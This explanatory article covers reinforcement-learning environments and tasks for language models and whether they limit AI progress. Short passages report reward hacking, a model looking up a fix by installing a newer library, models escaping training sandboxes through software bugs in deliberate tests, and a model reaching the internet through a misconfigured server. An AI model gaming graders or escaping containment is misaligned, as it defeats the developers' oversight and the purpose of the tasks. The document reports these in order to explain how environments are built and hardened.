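# Training tasks and reinforcement-learning environments as a bottleneck in AI progress

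## Tasks, environments and learning algorithms: the background

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. A model attempts a task, a test or a judge scores the attempt, and the training procedure changes the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models apply RL after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. A model may learn a lot about Python in pretraining, for example, and then practise completing tasks with it during RL. Someone has to choose those tasks and define what counts as completing them.

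### The training loop

In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters to fix bugs in Python software. Their set-up is a good example of the reinforcement-learning loop. Each iteration drew tasks from a pool, 300 out of 7,249 in the first stage, and the model made ten separate attempts at each task. A complete attempt, from the first command to the final submission, is called a rollout or, in many papers, a trajectory. A program then ran the tests that came with the task and scored the rollout 1 if the repaired code passed and 0 if it failed, minus a penalty that grew once the rollout went past ten steps. The learning algorithm compared the ten scores for each task and adjusted the model's parameters. The adjusted model then made the attempts in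 the next iteration.

Over more than a hundred such iterations, the model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test built from real bug reports, rose from about 20% to 39%. An earlier warm-up phase had already raised it from 11% to about 20%. In that phase the model was trained to imitate its own successful attempts, mainly to stop it from writing badly formatted commands.

No one showed the model a correct repair at any point in the loop. RL needs a task the model can attempt, an environment to attempt it in, and a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, but it doesn't need worked answers.

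### What an environment and a task consist of

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as an executable set of rules. It has states, actions, transitions (what each action changes), observations returned to the model, and signals such as scores or test results. A task sits inside an environment and adds a goal, constraints, a starting state and a check on success. Papers often call this check a verifier. A plainer word is "grader", which can mean a test, a program, a model or a person.

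One of the tasks in Golubev and colleagues' data comes from DeepChem, an open-source library for machine learning in chemistry. A user had found that after removing one row from a ten-row dataset, the function that returns the dataset's shape still gave ten rows. The user guessed that the fix was "probably a simple one", and the human-written repair adds a single line.

| Part | In the DeepChem task |
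|---|---|
| States | The files, source code and running processes on an isolated machine |
| Actions | Shell commands, plus special commands to open, search and edit files and to submit |
| Transitions | What each command does: an edit changes a file, a submission ends the rollout |
| Observations | Printed output, error messages and exit codes |
| Signals | Nothing until the end, then pass or fail |
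| Goal | Make the function return the right shape after a row has gone |
| Constraints | Leave the existing tests alone and add none; at most 40 turns, later 80 |
| Starting state | The library's code at one particular commit, before the repair |
| Grader | A new test that builds ten rows, drops one and expects nine |

This arrangement is standard. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes nearly the same states and observations, and groups the commands into navigation, editing and execution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a very small teaching example with four actions (view, edit, run the tests, submit), a limit of 20 steps and a reward of 1 if every test passes.

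The model never sees the whole state. It sees only its past commands and their output, and must run more commands to learn anything else about the code. The grader checks even less. The DeepChem task lists one test that must go from failing to passing and no older tests that must keep passing, so a repair that passed the listed test but broke another part of the library would still score 1. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score without doing what the task's designer wanted.

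The meaning of "environment" varies widely. *The Training Grounds* (Lee, 2026) uses it to include the tasks, the grader and the harness, which is the software that supplies a model's tools, instructions and memory while it works. This definition is reasonable for describing what an engineer has to build, but poor for asking whether new rules matter more than new goals, because both would count as a change of environment.

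### From scores to a changed model

Turning a set of scores into an update is the job of the learning algorithm. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced as a cheaper variant of an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO needs a second neural network to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO drops the second network and grades on a curve. It takes a group of rollouts on the same task, and gives rollout $i$, with score $r_i$, the advantage

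$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group's scores.

Take eight rollouts of which two succeed. The mean score is 0.25. The squared deviation is 0.5625 for each success and 0.0625 for each failure, which averages out at 0.1875, and the square root of that is 0.433. So each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. (This divides by the number of rollouts when averaging, as Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, write it out. Dividing by seven instead gives +1.62 and −0.54, and *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on this convention.)

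The update then raises the probability of every token (a word or fragment of a word) that the model produced in the two successful rollouts, and lowers the probability of those in the six failures. A cap removes the incentive to move any token's probability very far in one update. All tokens in a rollout share the same advantage, so if a successful repair included a dozen pointless searches, the searches get as much credit as the line that fixed the bug. Golubev and colleagues consider it a basic weakness of the approach that thousands of tokens share a single advantage value.

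A success counts for more when it is rare. If one of eight rollouts succeeds, its advantage is about 2.65, but if seven succeed, each of them has an advantage of only about 0.38. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Some researchers have proposed leaving out the division. If all eight rollouts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task in that round.

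The algorithm therefore learns what good work looks like only from differences between the model's own attempts at the same task, so the choice of task and grader directly affects the update.

### Pass rate, pass@k and transfer

The share of a model's rollouts on a task that succeed is its pass rate, 25% in the worked example. A related measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ rollouts succeeds. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it from $n$ rollouts with $c$ successes by working out how often a random draw of $k$ of them would contain only failures:

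$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With two successes in eight attempts and $k = 4$, 15 of the 70 possible draws contain no success, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. Treating 25% as the true pass rate and computing 1 − 0.75⁴ gives 0.68. Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k.

A model can solve many more tasks when it gets several attempts instead of one. Golubev and colleagues' final model fixed 39.0% of the SWE-bench Verified bugs on an average single attempt, but 58.4% at least once in ten attempts. There were therefore many bugs that the model could fix only some of the time.

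Neither measure is much use for the wider question if the test tasks are also the training tasks. The wider question is about transfer, which is improvement on tasks or environments not used in training. To measure it, researchers hold some material out, and the value of the test depends on how different that material is from the training material. Shao and colleagues found transfer to similar material when they ran RL on English mathematics problems only. Scores rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, an English test of competition problems, and from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese mathematics test.

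*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between testing a model on held-out tasks and testing it on held-out worlds, which is harder. A held-out task might be a new bug in a repository (a project's collection of code) that the model has already practised on, while a held-out world would be a repository it has never seen. The paper's software tests use held-out worlds, but its web-browsing tests use only held-out tasks, so good results in web browsing support a weaker claim.

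### Three ways to add training data

Suppose a lab wants to give its model twice as much practice, starting from the setup in *EnvSched* (2026). That setup has 51 environments with 2,550 tasks, an average of 50 each, and uses eight rollouts for each task in a batch. One pass through all the tasks takes 20,400 rollouts.

The lab could double its total to 40,800 rollouts in three ways. It could make sixteen rollouts per task instead of eight, write another 2,550 tasks for the same 51 environments, or build 51 more environments, with fifty tasks each, in which the model has different actions available or the same actions have different effects. Zhang and colleagues call these trajectory scaling (also known as rollout scaling), task scaling and environment scaling. Because all three produce the same number of rollouts, you can't tell from the total which one the lab used.

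Adding rollouts, tasks or environments changes what is new to the model. More rollouts give it more attempts at the same problems, which sharpens the comparison within each group and improves the odds of catching a rare success. More tasks give it new goals under familiar rules, while more environments change the rules. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes training in environments built around files, search and code. Habits from one of these could fail in another, because a coding model can run a test to check its answer, while a model searching the web has to weigh incomplete and conflicting evidence.

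Zhang and colleagues propose a behavioural test for how different the rules must be before an environment counts as new. Two versions are the same environment for the model if no way of acting would reveal a difference in what it observes or in the signals it receives, however much the underlying code differs. They also ask that an environment be reusable, so they count a program that generates websites but checks only the pages and buttons that particular tasks need as task scaling.

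He and colleagues divide changes differently, into three levels. The lowest is a change of content, such as a new bug report on the same repository, which they do not count as a new environment. The next is a change of structure, such as replacing a Python session that forgets earlier commands with one that remembers them. The highest is a new world, such as another repository, app or website.

The two schemes seem to classify a common case differently. When a model has the same shell commands but works in a repository it has not seen before, Zhang and colleagues' definition appears to treat this as a new starting state, and hence a new task. He and colleagues' scheme treats it as a new world, the largest change on their scale. Neither choice is wrong, but two papers can both report that more environments help and mean different things by "more environments".

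### The question

For a long time, games were the standard training tasks for reinforcement learning (RL). In 2013 researchers at DeepMind, a London company, trained neural networks to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, using the game's score as the reward. In 2016 the company's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. Games provided a ready-made environment and indisputable grading, but the skills learned were of little use outside the game. Language models made it possible to train on a much wider range of tasks. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first prominent model to learn to produce long chains of reasoning through RL, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own training method soon afterwards in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 rollouts (attempts) per question, and simple rules graded the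 results by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the code against test cases. In a version with no imitation phase before RL, accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. The environment was still very simple, since the model received a question and returned an answer without interacting with anything in between.

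Results like that raise the question of what follows if learning methods keep improving. Here, a strong learning algorithm is one that reliably raises the pass rate on any task with a usable reward, meaning a reward that the model can sometimes earn and that separates better attempts from worse. In an encouraging theoretical result, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) proved in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* that with enough data, GRPO does as well as an idealised method with perfect information about how good the current model is. Training has been less reliable in practice. Partway through Golubev and colleagues' training, a software upgrade changed how the model sampled its words. Scores rose at first, then fell within five to ten iterations, and recovered only after the team restored the old sampling.

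Even a strong algorithm in this sense does not guarantee transfer to other tasks. It makes the model better at the tasks it trains on, which may not be the right ones.

In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, Ngo (2020) asked whether researchers with 10,000 times the computing power of 2020, and algorithms from ten years ahead, would know what to apply them to if they wanted to get much closer to general intelligence. If not, Ngo argued, environments will become the bottleneck unless somebody works on them in the meantime. Ngo was worried because chess, Go and StarCraft had each once looked like a test of general intelligence, but each had produced a narrow specialist. A commenter objected that nobody had ever failed to solve Go for lack of a good Go simulator, and that researchers still had plenty of unsolved environments to work on. Ngo granted that the claim was much weaker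 for 2020 than for the decades to come.

The claim is that a lab with effort to spare would now gain more from new tasks and environments than from a better algorithm, a better pretrained model or more computing power.

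## How a training environment is designed, built and tested

Environments may limit AI progress partly because good ones are hard to make. People build three main kinds by hand: software repositories, working copies of websites and office programs, and simulated jobs scored against a list of criteria. The steps are much the same for all three. Builders pick a piece of work to imitate, build the setting and tools, and write the prompt and grader. Then they have people and models attempt the task, mostly to find its flaws.

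### Software repositories

A repository task usually starts from an existing bug fix. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, programmers propose changes as pull requests, which often include a description of the bug and some new tests. The builder gives the model the code as it stood just before the change, with the bug description as the prompt, and hides the fix and the new tests. Those tests then serve as the grader.

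Most pull requests are unsuitable for making training tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how SWE-rebench, a public collection of tasks, selects them. The project must have accepted the change, the description must explain the problem properly, and the change must touch more than one file and add or alter tests. The old code must also run again, with the right versions of Python and every library, inside a container (an isolated software system that a program can start and delete as needed). SWE-rebench automates these steps. It began with about 450,000 pull requests and ended with 21,336 tasks, fewer than one in twenty.

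The grader needs two lists of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests pass on both the old and the repaired code, and catch a repair that breaks something else. The DeepChem task had no pass-to-pass tests. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi describes checking both lists with and without the original repair, and repeating the check eight times. Repeating it helps find tests that pass or fail more or less at random, which would reward a model for luck.

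Writing the prompt is difficult because it needs enough detail for the model being trained to work out what the tests require, but not so much that it gives away the answer. Bug reports can lack this detail because programmers write them for colleagues who already know the project. When a report is complete, Xiaomi uses it as it is. Otherwise, a language model writes one from the repair and the surrounding code, with instructions to leave out details that would reveal the solution.

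The builder also has to remove the answer from the environment. A repository stores its own history, so an unedited copy contains the real repair in a later commit (a saved version of the code). Running the repaired code to check the tests can also leave the repair in compiled files and caches. Xiaomi deletes later commits, build logs, leftover patches and any cache that might hold the solution, but keeps the outside libraries the project needs to run.

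### Websites and office programs

Builders copy websites and programs that people use every day. Kourabi and Patel describe companies that hire overseas developers to reproduce the interfaces of sites like DoorDash and Uber Eats, while others rebuild Slack, Salesforce or Gmail. One supplier, Deeptune, recreated hundreds of business applications in two years (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

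Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at AI labs and environment start-ups for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026. They give a copy of Airbnb as an example of an environment. The builder fills the site with realistic listings and prices, and makes the search filters work. The model receives a structured description of each page and replies with actions, such as clicking a button or typing in a field. The model might be prompted to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for a given city and dates, and the grader checks its answer. In a copy of Excel, the model might be prompted to make a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare the result with a reference solution.

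The copy has to return to the same starting state before every rollout. Otherwise a flat the model books in one rollout would be missing from the next, and the scores would not be comparable. Control over the state also allows better grading. The data company Scale says its graders look for measurable changes in the system, whereas a weaker grader would accept any plausible text. For a booking task, that would mean checking the database for the booking.

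Building the copy well is the difficult part. A lab researcher told Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning builders let an AI write it and barely check the result. The researcher thought this made a large share of the environments on offer useless. A broken filter, for example, can make a task impossible or teach the model to work around a fault that exists only in the copy.

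One good copy of an application can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often holds only one. Companies that own the original software have a head start. Google already runs Sheets, Docs and Maps, and can see how people use them. Kourabi and Patel report that it has also tightened its limits on automated access to products such as Gmail, which makes them harder for others to copy.

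### Professional tasks with a rubric

Much office work can't be checked by running a test. For example, a reply to a customer can get the facts of the case right but misstate the refund policy. For such tasks, builders write a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or a model can check one at a time.

*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a large training environment from the data company Surge AI. The model works in customer support for a fictional online shop that sells computer parts. Surge's annotators filled the shop with more than 2,500 records of 14 types, such as customers, orders, warranties and promotions. The model has 23 tools for searching and changing these records. The records depend on one another, so answering a single question may require looking up an order, then a product, then its warranty terms.

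The builders included some of the messiness of a real company's data, such as conflicting timestamps and incomplete records. The search tool returns at most ten results and doesn't indicate when there are more. When GPT-5.2 was asked for all the November orders of one product, its search returned ten, going back only to November 18, and it reported them as the full list.

Domain experts wrote the tasks and the rubrics. One criterion, for example, requires the reply to point out that the power supply is too weak for the graphics card. A language model reads the final reply and marks each criterion as met or not met. A rollout passes the task only if it meets every criterion. The best model that Mehta and colleagues tested in February 2026 passed 30.8% of the tasks.

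Other companies go directly to the people who do the work. Plato, a San Francisco start-up, pays professionals in fields such as accounting and healthcare administration to rebuild their own jobs as simulations (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices where AI agents learn*). According to Kourabi and Patel, contractors at the larger data firms usually sign on for at least three months and write both the tasks and the expected solutions.

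### Testing, repair and retirement

Whoever writes a task already knows the answer, so they have trouble noticing what the prompt leaves out. One remedy is a blind solve, in which a second person attempts the task without seeing the solution. A start-up founder told Barber and Denain that a task no model ever solves may be infeasible, unless another annotator has solved it blind.

When a second person solves a task blind, the problems they can find depend on the kind of environment. In a code repository, the original fix shows that a solution exists, so the blind solve tests whether someone could find it from the prompt. On a copied website, the second person may find a button that doesn't work. When a rubric is used for grading, a second expert may give a good answer that loses marks because the rubric's author never thought of it.

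Then the builders run models on the task. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a procedure for code in which an agent makes four attempts. A second agent, the auditor, receives the prompt, the tests, the original repair and the full record of all four attempts. It works out what a correct solution requires, judges each attempt and compares its verdict with the score. If the auditor rejects an attempt that passed, the tests have probably missed something. If it approves one that failed, the tests may be too strict, or the software may have crashed. The auditor can also be wrong, so a disagreement only sends the task back for review.

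Repair often means changing the grader. Xiaomi would rewrite or delete a test that requires the exact wording of an error message the prompt never mentions. For office tasks, it collects attempts from stronger and weaker models and loosens or tightens the criteria accordingly. It also writes fake solutions that look right without doing the job, to see whether they earn credit. One founder told Barber and Denain that checking a grader against reward hacking takes "many many iterations".

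Trial runs also show how hard a task is. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, drops tasks that the current model solves reliably or never solves, since neither would teach it anything. That filter and one other left about 2,000 tasks for training in general tool use. As the model improves, a task can become too easy, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding it once the model passes it around 70% of the time.

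Retiring a task costs more for some environments than for others. A repository with only one task goes out of use when that task is retired, though setting up another is fairly cheap. A website copy or a simulated company stays in use and only needs new tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that labs reuse the website copies they buy for later models, and Surge has added tasks to its computer shop since the training run that Mehta and colleagues describe.

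### Realism against speed

Each training step for MiMo-V2.6 used 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or about 25,000 rollouts. Developers could not run that many on a real Salesforce account, because the service would limit the traffic and nobody could restore the customer records afterwards. Li and colleagues also cite cost, safety and privacy as reasons to avoid live systems.

For office work, Xiaomi compromises by using real files, or files modelled on real ones, with local imitations of the software. The imitations reproduce the original's output formats and even its error messages, and each rollout gets its own isolated copy. But an imitation covers only a chosen set of operations, so the model can't learn to use the real program's other operations there.

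A more realistic environment isn't always better for learning. *MiMo-V2.6* argues against training a coding model inside the commercial harnesses that customers use. Those products add instructions and safeguards that the grader doesn't measure, so a model in training can ignore them without lowering its score. Xiaomi instead built a set of minimal harnesses and varied them from task to task.

How much realism is worth building into an environment is mostly guesswork at the moment. Mehta and colleagues think that realistic workflows helped their model, but they have not trained it on a cruder version of the shop for comparison, and list that as future work. Li and colleagues find that researchers have good ways to check whether an environment works correctly, but have done much less to measure its fidelity, diversity or complexity.

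### What to score, and how

The simplest grader scores only the outcome. This lets the model find its own method, but a rollout with hundreds of actions then receives a single score, and on a hard task that score may be zero every time.

Partial credit can let a model learn from a task even when no rollout meets every criterion. In training, Mehta and colleagues reward the fraction of criteria that a rollout meets. If a task has ten criteria, and eight of 16 rollouts meet six of them while the other eight meet eight, all-or-nothing scoring gives every rollout 0 and the model learns nothing. With fractions, the scores are 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the better rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the worse ones −1. The drawback is that a rollout could meet nine criteria, refund the wrong customer and still score 0.9. Mehta and colleagues report their results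 using all-or-nothing scoring.

A grader can also score how an agent reached its result. Plato does this, including checking whether the agent followed the rules, and says it stops agents from gaming the test. The risk is that the builder rewards one method and penalizes a better one. In the computer shop, Claude Opus 4.6 priced a custom PC by adding up the parts, while in some other attempts the agent also checked whether the shop sold the same machine ready-made for less. Under a rubric that required the first method step by step, the more helpful answer would have received a lower score.

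For office tasks, Xiaomi adds checks for unwanted changes to unrelated files and databases. These checks catch a model that does damage on the way to a correct result, without prescribing the steps it takes.

Designers also have to choose between grading with an exact test and grading with a judging model. Xiaomi used an exact test for its security tasks, in which the model has to write an input that triggers a particular known bug. Large programs can crash in dozens of other ways, and judging models gave different verdicts on the same input from one run to the next. So the grader checks the type of error and the function where it happened against the original crash report, and accepts only an exact match. This is fast and always gives the same result. But to be fair, the prompt has to name the error and the function, which makes the task narrower than a real search for bugs.

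A slide deck or web page has no exact answer to compare it with. One researcher told Barber and Denain that even in code, many solutions pass the tests and some are much better engineered than others. In Xiaomi's office tasks, code checks things like database values and file formats, while a model judges the open-ended parts. Xiaomi compares the verdicts of several judging models to find ambiguous criteria, but warns that agreement between judges doesn't prove the criteria are the right ones. Mehta and colleagues try to keep their judge reliable by giving it only small factual claims to check. This sounds sensible, but they don't report how often the judge agrees with a person.

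Grading also uses computing power. It accounted for 12.7% of the cost of reinforcement learning for the larger MiMo model, because Xiaomi uses models to compare whole attempts with each other, even when every attempt passes the tests.

### Live internet or a closed copy

With live internet access, a model can practise on the same web it will use after release, but it can also look up the answers. When Xiaomi's model had to fix a bug in pytest, a popular testing tool, it installed a newer version and read the fix there. Live pages also change between rollouts, so the problem may differ between two attempts at the same task.

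At least one leading lab has now moved to closed training environments for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, states that the company trains its frontier models without live internet access. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that the models use a stored version of the web instead. In September, a model had reached the internet through a misconfigured server, and OpenAI stopped its main training work for almost two weeks.

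Keeping an environment closed is difficult. OpenAI had its strongest models try to break out of the new arrangement, and some escaped their sandboxes through a series of software bugs, which the company then helped to fix. Kitson adds that OpenAI considers complete isolation unworkable for now because some of its monitoring and testing needs outside connections.

The closed copy has its own drawbacks. Someone must decide in advance which pages and software libraries to store, and the copy goes out of date. A stored page also can't process an order or generate a reply to an email, so any task that requires acting on a website still needs a working imitation of the site.

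### Who builds environments, and why quality is hard to scale

Barber and Denain found four groups of builders. Specialist start-ups sell environments to the labs. Older data companies, such as Surge and Mercor, used to sell mainly human-labelled data and now also sell environments. The labs have their own teams, which saves them the supplier's margin and keeps their training plans secret. One founder had recently seen "substantially more in-housing". Software companies such as Salesforce are natural partners because they know the quirks of their own products best.

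Building an environment is mostly software engineering. Writing good tasks takes knowledge of the field and a sense of what current models can and can't do, both of which one founder rated above machine-learning skills. A researcher at one of the newer labs thought that a very heavy user of a coding assistant might be better than an AI researcher at finding the limits of a model's abilities. The industry divides the work in a similar way. When Mercor bought Deeptune in July 2026, Mercor's network of experts was writing tasks and graders, and Deeptune's engineers were building the software to run them in, according to Riley.

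Finding experts is apparently easier than supervising their work. One founder told Barber and Denain that "managing them and doing quality control is hard," and another said that the only limit on the company's revenue was the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required standard. According to a lab researcher, someone has to keep contractors motivated, make sure they aren't using a chatbot to do the work, and confirm that the tasks were actually checked. People who can do all this are scarce.

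Hiring more experts doesn't solve the problem, because they produce more tasks and each task needs its own blind solve, trial runs and repairs. Someone also has to tell whether a task is hard or merely broken, which takes about as much expertise as writing it. Many of the interviewees sell environments and have an interest in calling quality scarce, but the researchers at labs, who are on the buying side, also said it was scarce.

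Labs have tried to standardise some of the work. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and has set up a platform for dealing with them. They also believe that it requires these companies to build on particular sandbox software in most domains. OpenAI runs its contractors' work through an internal system called Feather.

By October 2026 Xiaomi had gone further and given much of the checking to models. Models audit the trial attempts, and a "hack agent" searches each environment for leaked answers. This agent found many loopholes that Xiaomi had not noticed during training. It kept finding new ones after each round of repairs, so Xiaomi repeated the process until it found no more. Xiaomi's employees still supply some of the raw material by contributing real requests from their daily programming, and the company buys more tasks from outside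 vendors.

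## The case that tasks and environments are the main limit

In the 2020 essay, Ngo asks what kind of practice could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can learn almost any intellectual task a person can. Ngo wrote it years before AI labs began buying environments in bulk, so it doesn't cover prices or suppliers. Later writers turned the same worry into a claim about where labs should spend their money.

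### Easy paths and hard paths

Ngo asks how much better a generally intelligent model would score in a training environment than a narrow one, and whether training would ever produce the general model. Training changes a model in small steps, and each step tends to go in whatever direction raises the score soonest. An environment could give a generally intelligent model a much higher score and still never produce one, because narrow tricks raise the score earlier and the model gets stuck using them.

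The easy paths hypothesis is that many environments do well on both counts, so researchers could pick almost any rich setting and add computing power. The hard paths hypothesis is that such environments are rare, even among elaborate ones with many separate tasks. Most models would then become specialists unless designers found the features that prevent it. Ngo mentions a few candidates: agents that compete and so keep making the task harder for one another, realistic simulations, and certain kinds of human feedback. The argument assumes that researchers build few biases towards any way of thinking into the model itself, so that it learns mostly from the environment.

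The main evidence for hard paths is that training on chess, Go and StarCraft produced only specialised systems. Ngo argues that this happened because neural networks learn exactly what the feedback rewards, and large ones can memorise even random feedback. Training scores a model only on particular tasks, so it doesn't directly reward success on tasks the model has never seen. A wider range of tasks should help, but nobody can cover everything a general system ought to do.

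Ngo gives little weight to the apparent counterexample of human evolution, in which general intelligence arose even though nobody designed the environment to produce it. Only generally intelligent creatures can ask where general intelligence comes from, so they will always find that their own past was suitable, whether suitable environments are common or extremely rare. Our existence proves that general intelligence can evolve, but it is weak evidence of how likely that is. Ngo also lists many features of human life that may have helped, including large groups, cooked meat, long childhoods, teaching, dexterous fingers and a flexible voice. If our ancestors needed most of these at once, a designer would struggle to reproduce the combination.

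To get around our biased view of our own history, Ngo imagines giving another species as many neurons as a human has, without increasing its brain's weight or energy use. Only the animals' brains then evolve, for about a hundred million years, with no humans around. If easy paths to general intelligence are common, many species should reach it. Ngo expects that most would gain some useful skills but stop well short of advanced mathematics, because they live alone, can't handle complex tools or gain little from language.

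This is an intuition about an experiment nobody can run, and Ngo admits that it doesn't fully escape the problem with the human case, since chimpanzees share so much of our history. AI developers also have an advantage over evolution, because they can give a model gigabytes of language instead of waiting for it to invent some. Ngo answers that other ingredients may be harder to supply. Teaching a model to form scientific theories, for instance, might take thousands or millions of examples, and supplying them would slow the work a lot even if it were possible.

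### The objections of 2020

The commenter who pointed out that nobody ever lacked a Go simulator also gave other examples. Adding hundreds more Atari games would not have made Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that was notoriously hard for learning algorithms, any easier. OpenAI's Universe, a big collection of games and websites for training agents, failed even though it had plenty of tasks.

Ngo replied that these cases answer a different question, because researchers can have everything they need to beat Atari and still lack an environment that would bring them closer to AGI. Ngo suggested a possible example of such an environment: GPT-3's training text with the good reasoning carefully marked. Likewise, a lab with 10,000 times the computing power would exhaust the existing games and need something else to train on.

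GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced earlier that year, was a more awkward case for this view because it had become fairly general just by predicting text. One reader, who had considered hard paths a central reason to expect AGI later, now thought it more likely that the environment would be easy to design. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence for this. Another reader thought the problem with GPT-3 was its architecture, not its environment, and that some future design might learn to reason from the same text. Ngo doubted this because GPT-3 handled language well but arguably couldn't reason. Ngo saw this as a much weaker version of the lesson from chess, where a program had also mastered its task without becoming generally intelligent.

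The evidence so far favours Ngo's view over the second reader's. Models of the same broad design as GPT-3 became much better at reasoning once developers had them practise on problems with graded answers, as in *DeepSeek-R1*. This isn't a clean test, though, because DeepSeek also used a different learning method and started from a far stronger pretrained model.

### Pretraining had the internet

*Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025) argues for the bottleneck by comparing GPT-3 with AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero used more computing power than GPT-3 but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, translate and code. The paper attributes the difference mainly to the training data. The two systems also differed in architecture and training method, so the comparison can't isolate the data's effect, though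 no architecture could have learned to write essays or translate from Go games alone.

On this reading, GPT-3's success is consistent with environments being important, because the internet was an extremely rich training resource that people had written for other reasons and that cost almost nothing to collect. Kourabi and Patel say that RL has no equivalent yet, and that developers must build most of its tasks from scratch. They believe that some buyers have acquired failed start-ups only for their private code, to use it in making new coding environments. According to Barber and Denain, Kevin Lu's essay on the internet as training data also treats scaling environments as a key challenge for further progress.

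In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) estimate that DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. A person who spent five minutes on each, working nonstop, would need about six years to do them all. Writing GPT-3's training text would have taken tens of thousands of years. They then consider a lab that wants to use 1,000 times as much computing power on RL as DeepSeek did, about as much as a leading model uses in pretraining. If the lab repeats each task as often as DeepSeek did, it needs 1,000 times as many tasks, or about 6,000 years of human work. They round this up to 10,000 years and compare it to the effort behind Windows Server 2008 or the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

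The estimate is sensitive to that condition. A lab would need fewer tasks if it used the computing power to run more rollouts per task or to let the model think longer in each one. Barnett and colleagues say they have little data on this and claim only that their estimate is the right order of magnitude.

They propose using existing software, another stock of material that people have already made. In what they call replication training, the model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. The original program supplies the right answers for grading. They concede that thorough tests would still take a lot of engineering, that programmers seldom need an exact copy of a program, and that a model trained this way might not learn to manage a project.

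Morris (2025), in *How to scale RL to 10^26 FLOPs*, accepts that RL needs more data but calls the attempt to scale many environments at once "messy and complicated". He would rather find a way to apply RL to predicting ordinary web text, so that models learn to reason from the whole internet. If that worked well, the shortage of purpose-built environments would matter much less.

According to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, labs are mostly betting that training on millions of checkable tasks across thousands of environments will basically produce AGI. They hope a model will pick up general habits along the way, such as making progress on a vague problem for weeks despite errors.

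Zhang and colleagues add that a large stock of tasks isn't enough if the tasks all follow the same rules. In their view the bottleneck has moved from the capacity of models to the supply of experience, and today's agents often fail when the tools or feedback change. They define a measure of how much this matters. Let $V(E)$ be a model's average score on the tasks of environment $E$, after some chance to adapt, and let $E_0$ be the environment it trained in. The mismatch is

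$$\Delta_{\text{shift}} = \mathbb{E}_{E}\big[\,|V(E) - V(E_0)|\,\big]$$

where the average runs over all the environments of interest. A model that scores 80% at home and 50%, 60% and 90% in three other environments has a mismatch of 20 points, the average of 30, 20 and 10. The formula takes absolute values so that a good result in one place can't hide a bad one elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues observe that the mismatch can be greater than zero, and conclude that more tasks within one environment won't in general prepare a model for others. That follows almost from the definition. Only experiments can show how large the mismatch is for real models, and how much of it goes away when they train in more environments. Zhang and colleagues largely agree with the other side that where a product has a stable set of tools, writing more tasks for it may bring most of the benefit. They also accept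 that careful design by experts is often the quickest way to get a good environment. They claim only that new environments matter when a model has to cope with new rules.

### The cost of training on one task

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, which builds environments and sells them to leading AI labs. In August 2025 they predicted that within about a year labs would pay a few thousand dollars for each task used to train their flagship models. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025), they base the forecast on what it costs a lab to train on a task after buying it.

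They first estimated the length of a rollout. An attempt at a SWE-bench Verified task takes about 20,000 tokens, but in their experience the newest training tasks already took about 100,000. Epoch AI had found that lengths were growing fivefold a year, so they assumed 500,000. They priced these tokens at $15 per million, the rate xAI charged for Grok 4, reasoning that a lab could have sold the same computing power to customers. One rollout then costs $7.50. With 64 rollouts, the task costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 if the lab uses it in five runs.

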